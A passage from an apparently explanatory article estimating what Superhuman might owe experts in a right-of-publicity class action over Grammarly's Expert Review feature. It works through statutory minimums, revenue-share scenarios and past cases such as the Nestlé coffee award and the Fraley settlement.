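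An injunction would bring the experts no money, but it could help people whom the class leaves out. If the court ordered Superhuman not to display any real person's name on generated advice without permission, the British professor would benefit too. But Angwin has asked for a class under the part of Rule 23 for damages, not the part for injunctions, and the judge might hesitate to issue such a broad order for people outside the case.

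### Working out the sums

If the class had 500 members and California law applied to all of them, Superhuman would owe $375,000 at the $750 minimum. That is less than five hours' revenue for the company, which earns $700 million a year. If it paid each member the $2,000 that GPTZero offered Fenlon, the total would be $1 million. A total of $5 million would require $10,000 per member, or a class of 6,667 people at the $750 minimum.

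The profits are harder to estimate. Expert Review ran from August to March, so a subscriber who paid $12 in each of those eight calendar months paid $96. This is slightly generous, since the feature was available for just under seven months. Superhuman has not published the number of subscribers who had access to the feature, but a million is a convenient assumption. Together they would have paid $96 million, mostly for things other than Expert Review. The result depends on how much of that money a court credits to the experts' names:

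| Assumed share of subscription revenue | Revenue credited to the names | Average for each of 500 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $9,600 | $19 |
| 0.1% | $96,000 | $192 |
| 1% | $960,000 | $1,920 |
| 5% | $4.8 million | $9,600 |

These are revenues before costs. Under Section 3344, Angwin would have to prove only the gross revenue attributable to the unauthorised use, and Superhuman would then have to prove what expenses to deduct. But it would be hard to show how much revenue came from that use, because Grammarly's customers were also paying for a proofreader, a paraphraser and a plagiarism checker.

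Mehrotra told Times Higher Education that the feature "had very little usage" in the short time it was available. If 2% of subscribers tried it and it accounted for 5% of the value they got from Grammarly, its share of the revenue would be 0.1%, or $96,000, about a quarter of what the class would get from the $750 minimum. Some of the feature's value would have come from the advice rather than the names.

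Superhuman's logs can show how many customers used Expert Review, but Angwin might need marketing records or a survey to show how many paid because of it. People sometimes subscribe for a feature and never open it.

In 2005, a California jury awarded Russell Christoff, a former model, more than $15 million after he discovered that Nestlé had used his photograph on jars of Taster's Choice coffee. Nearly all of the award came from Nestlé's profits on the coffee, 5% of which the jury credited to his face. The courts later overturned the award in a dispute about the time limit for suing. Even 5% would leave Angwin's class just short of $5 million in the table, and that share is probably far too high for Expert Review. Everyone who bought the coffee could see Christoff on the jar, while most Grammarly customers apparently never saw the experts' names.

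At 1%, which still seems generous, the minimum and the credited revenue would total $1,335,000, or $2,670 for each expert before costs and lawyers' fees. If the class had 5,000 members, the $750 minimum would total $3.75 million, but each expert's average share of the credited revenue would fall to $192.

New York law provides neither the minimum nor the profits, so the New York subclass would have to prove each person's injury or agree on a formula with Superhuman. Most certified class actions end in a settlement, and the amount may have little to do with the statute. The Facebook users in *Fraley* sued under Section 3344, and in 2013 a judge approved a $20 million settlement that paid $15 to each person who filed a claim, a fiftieth of the statutory minimum. That class had about 150 million members. With a class of 500, Superhuman could pay every member the full $750 for a total of $375,000.
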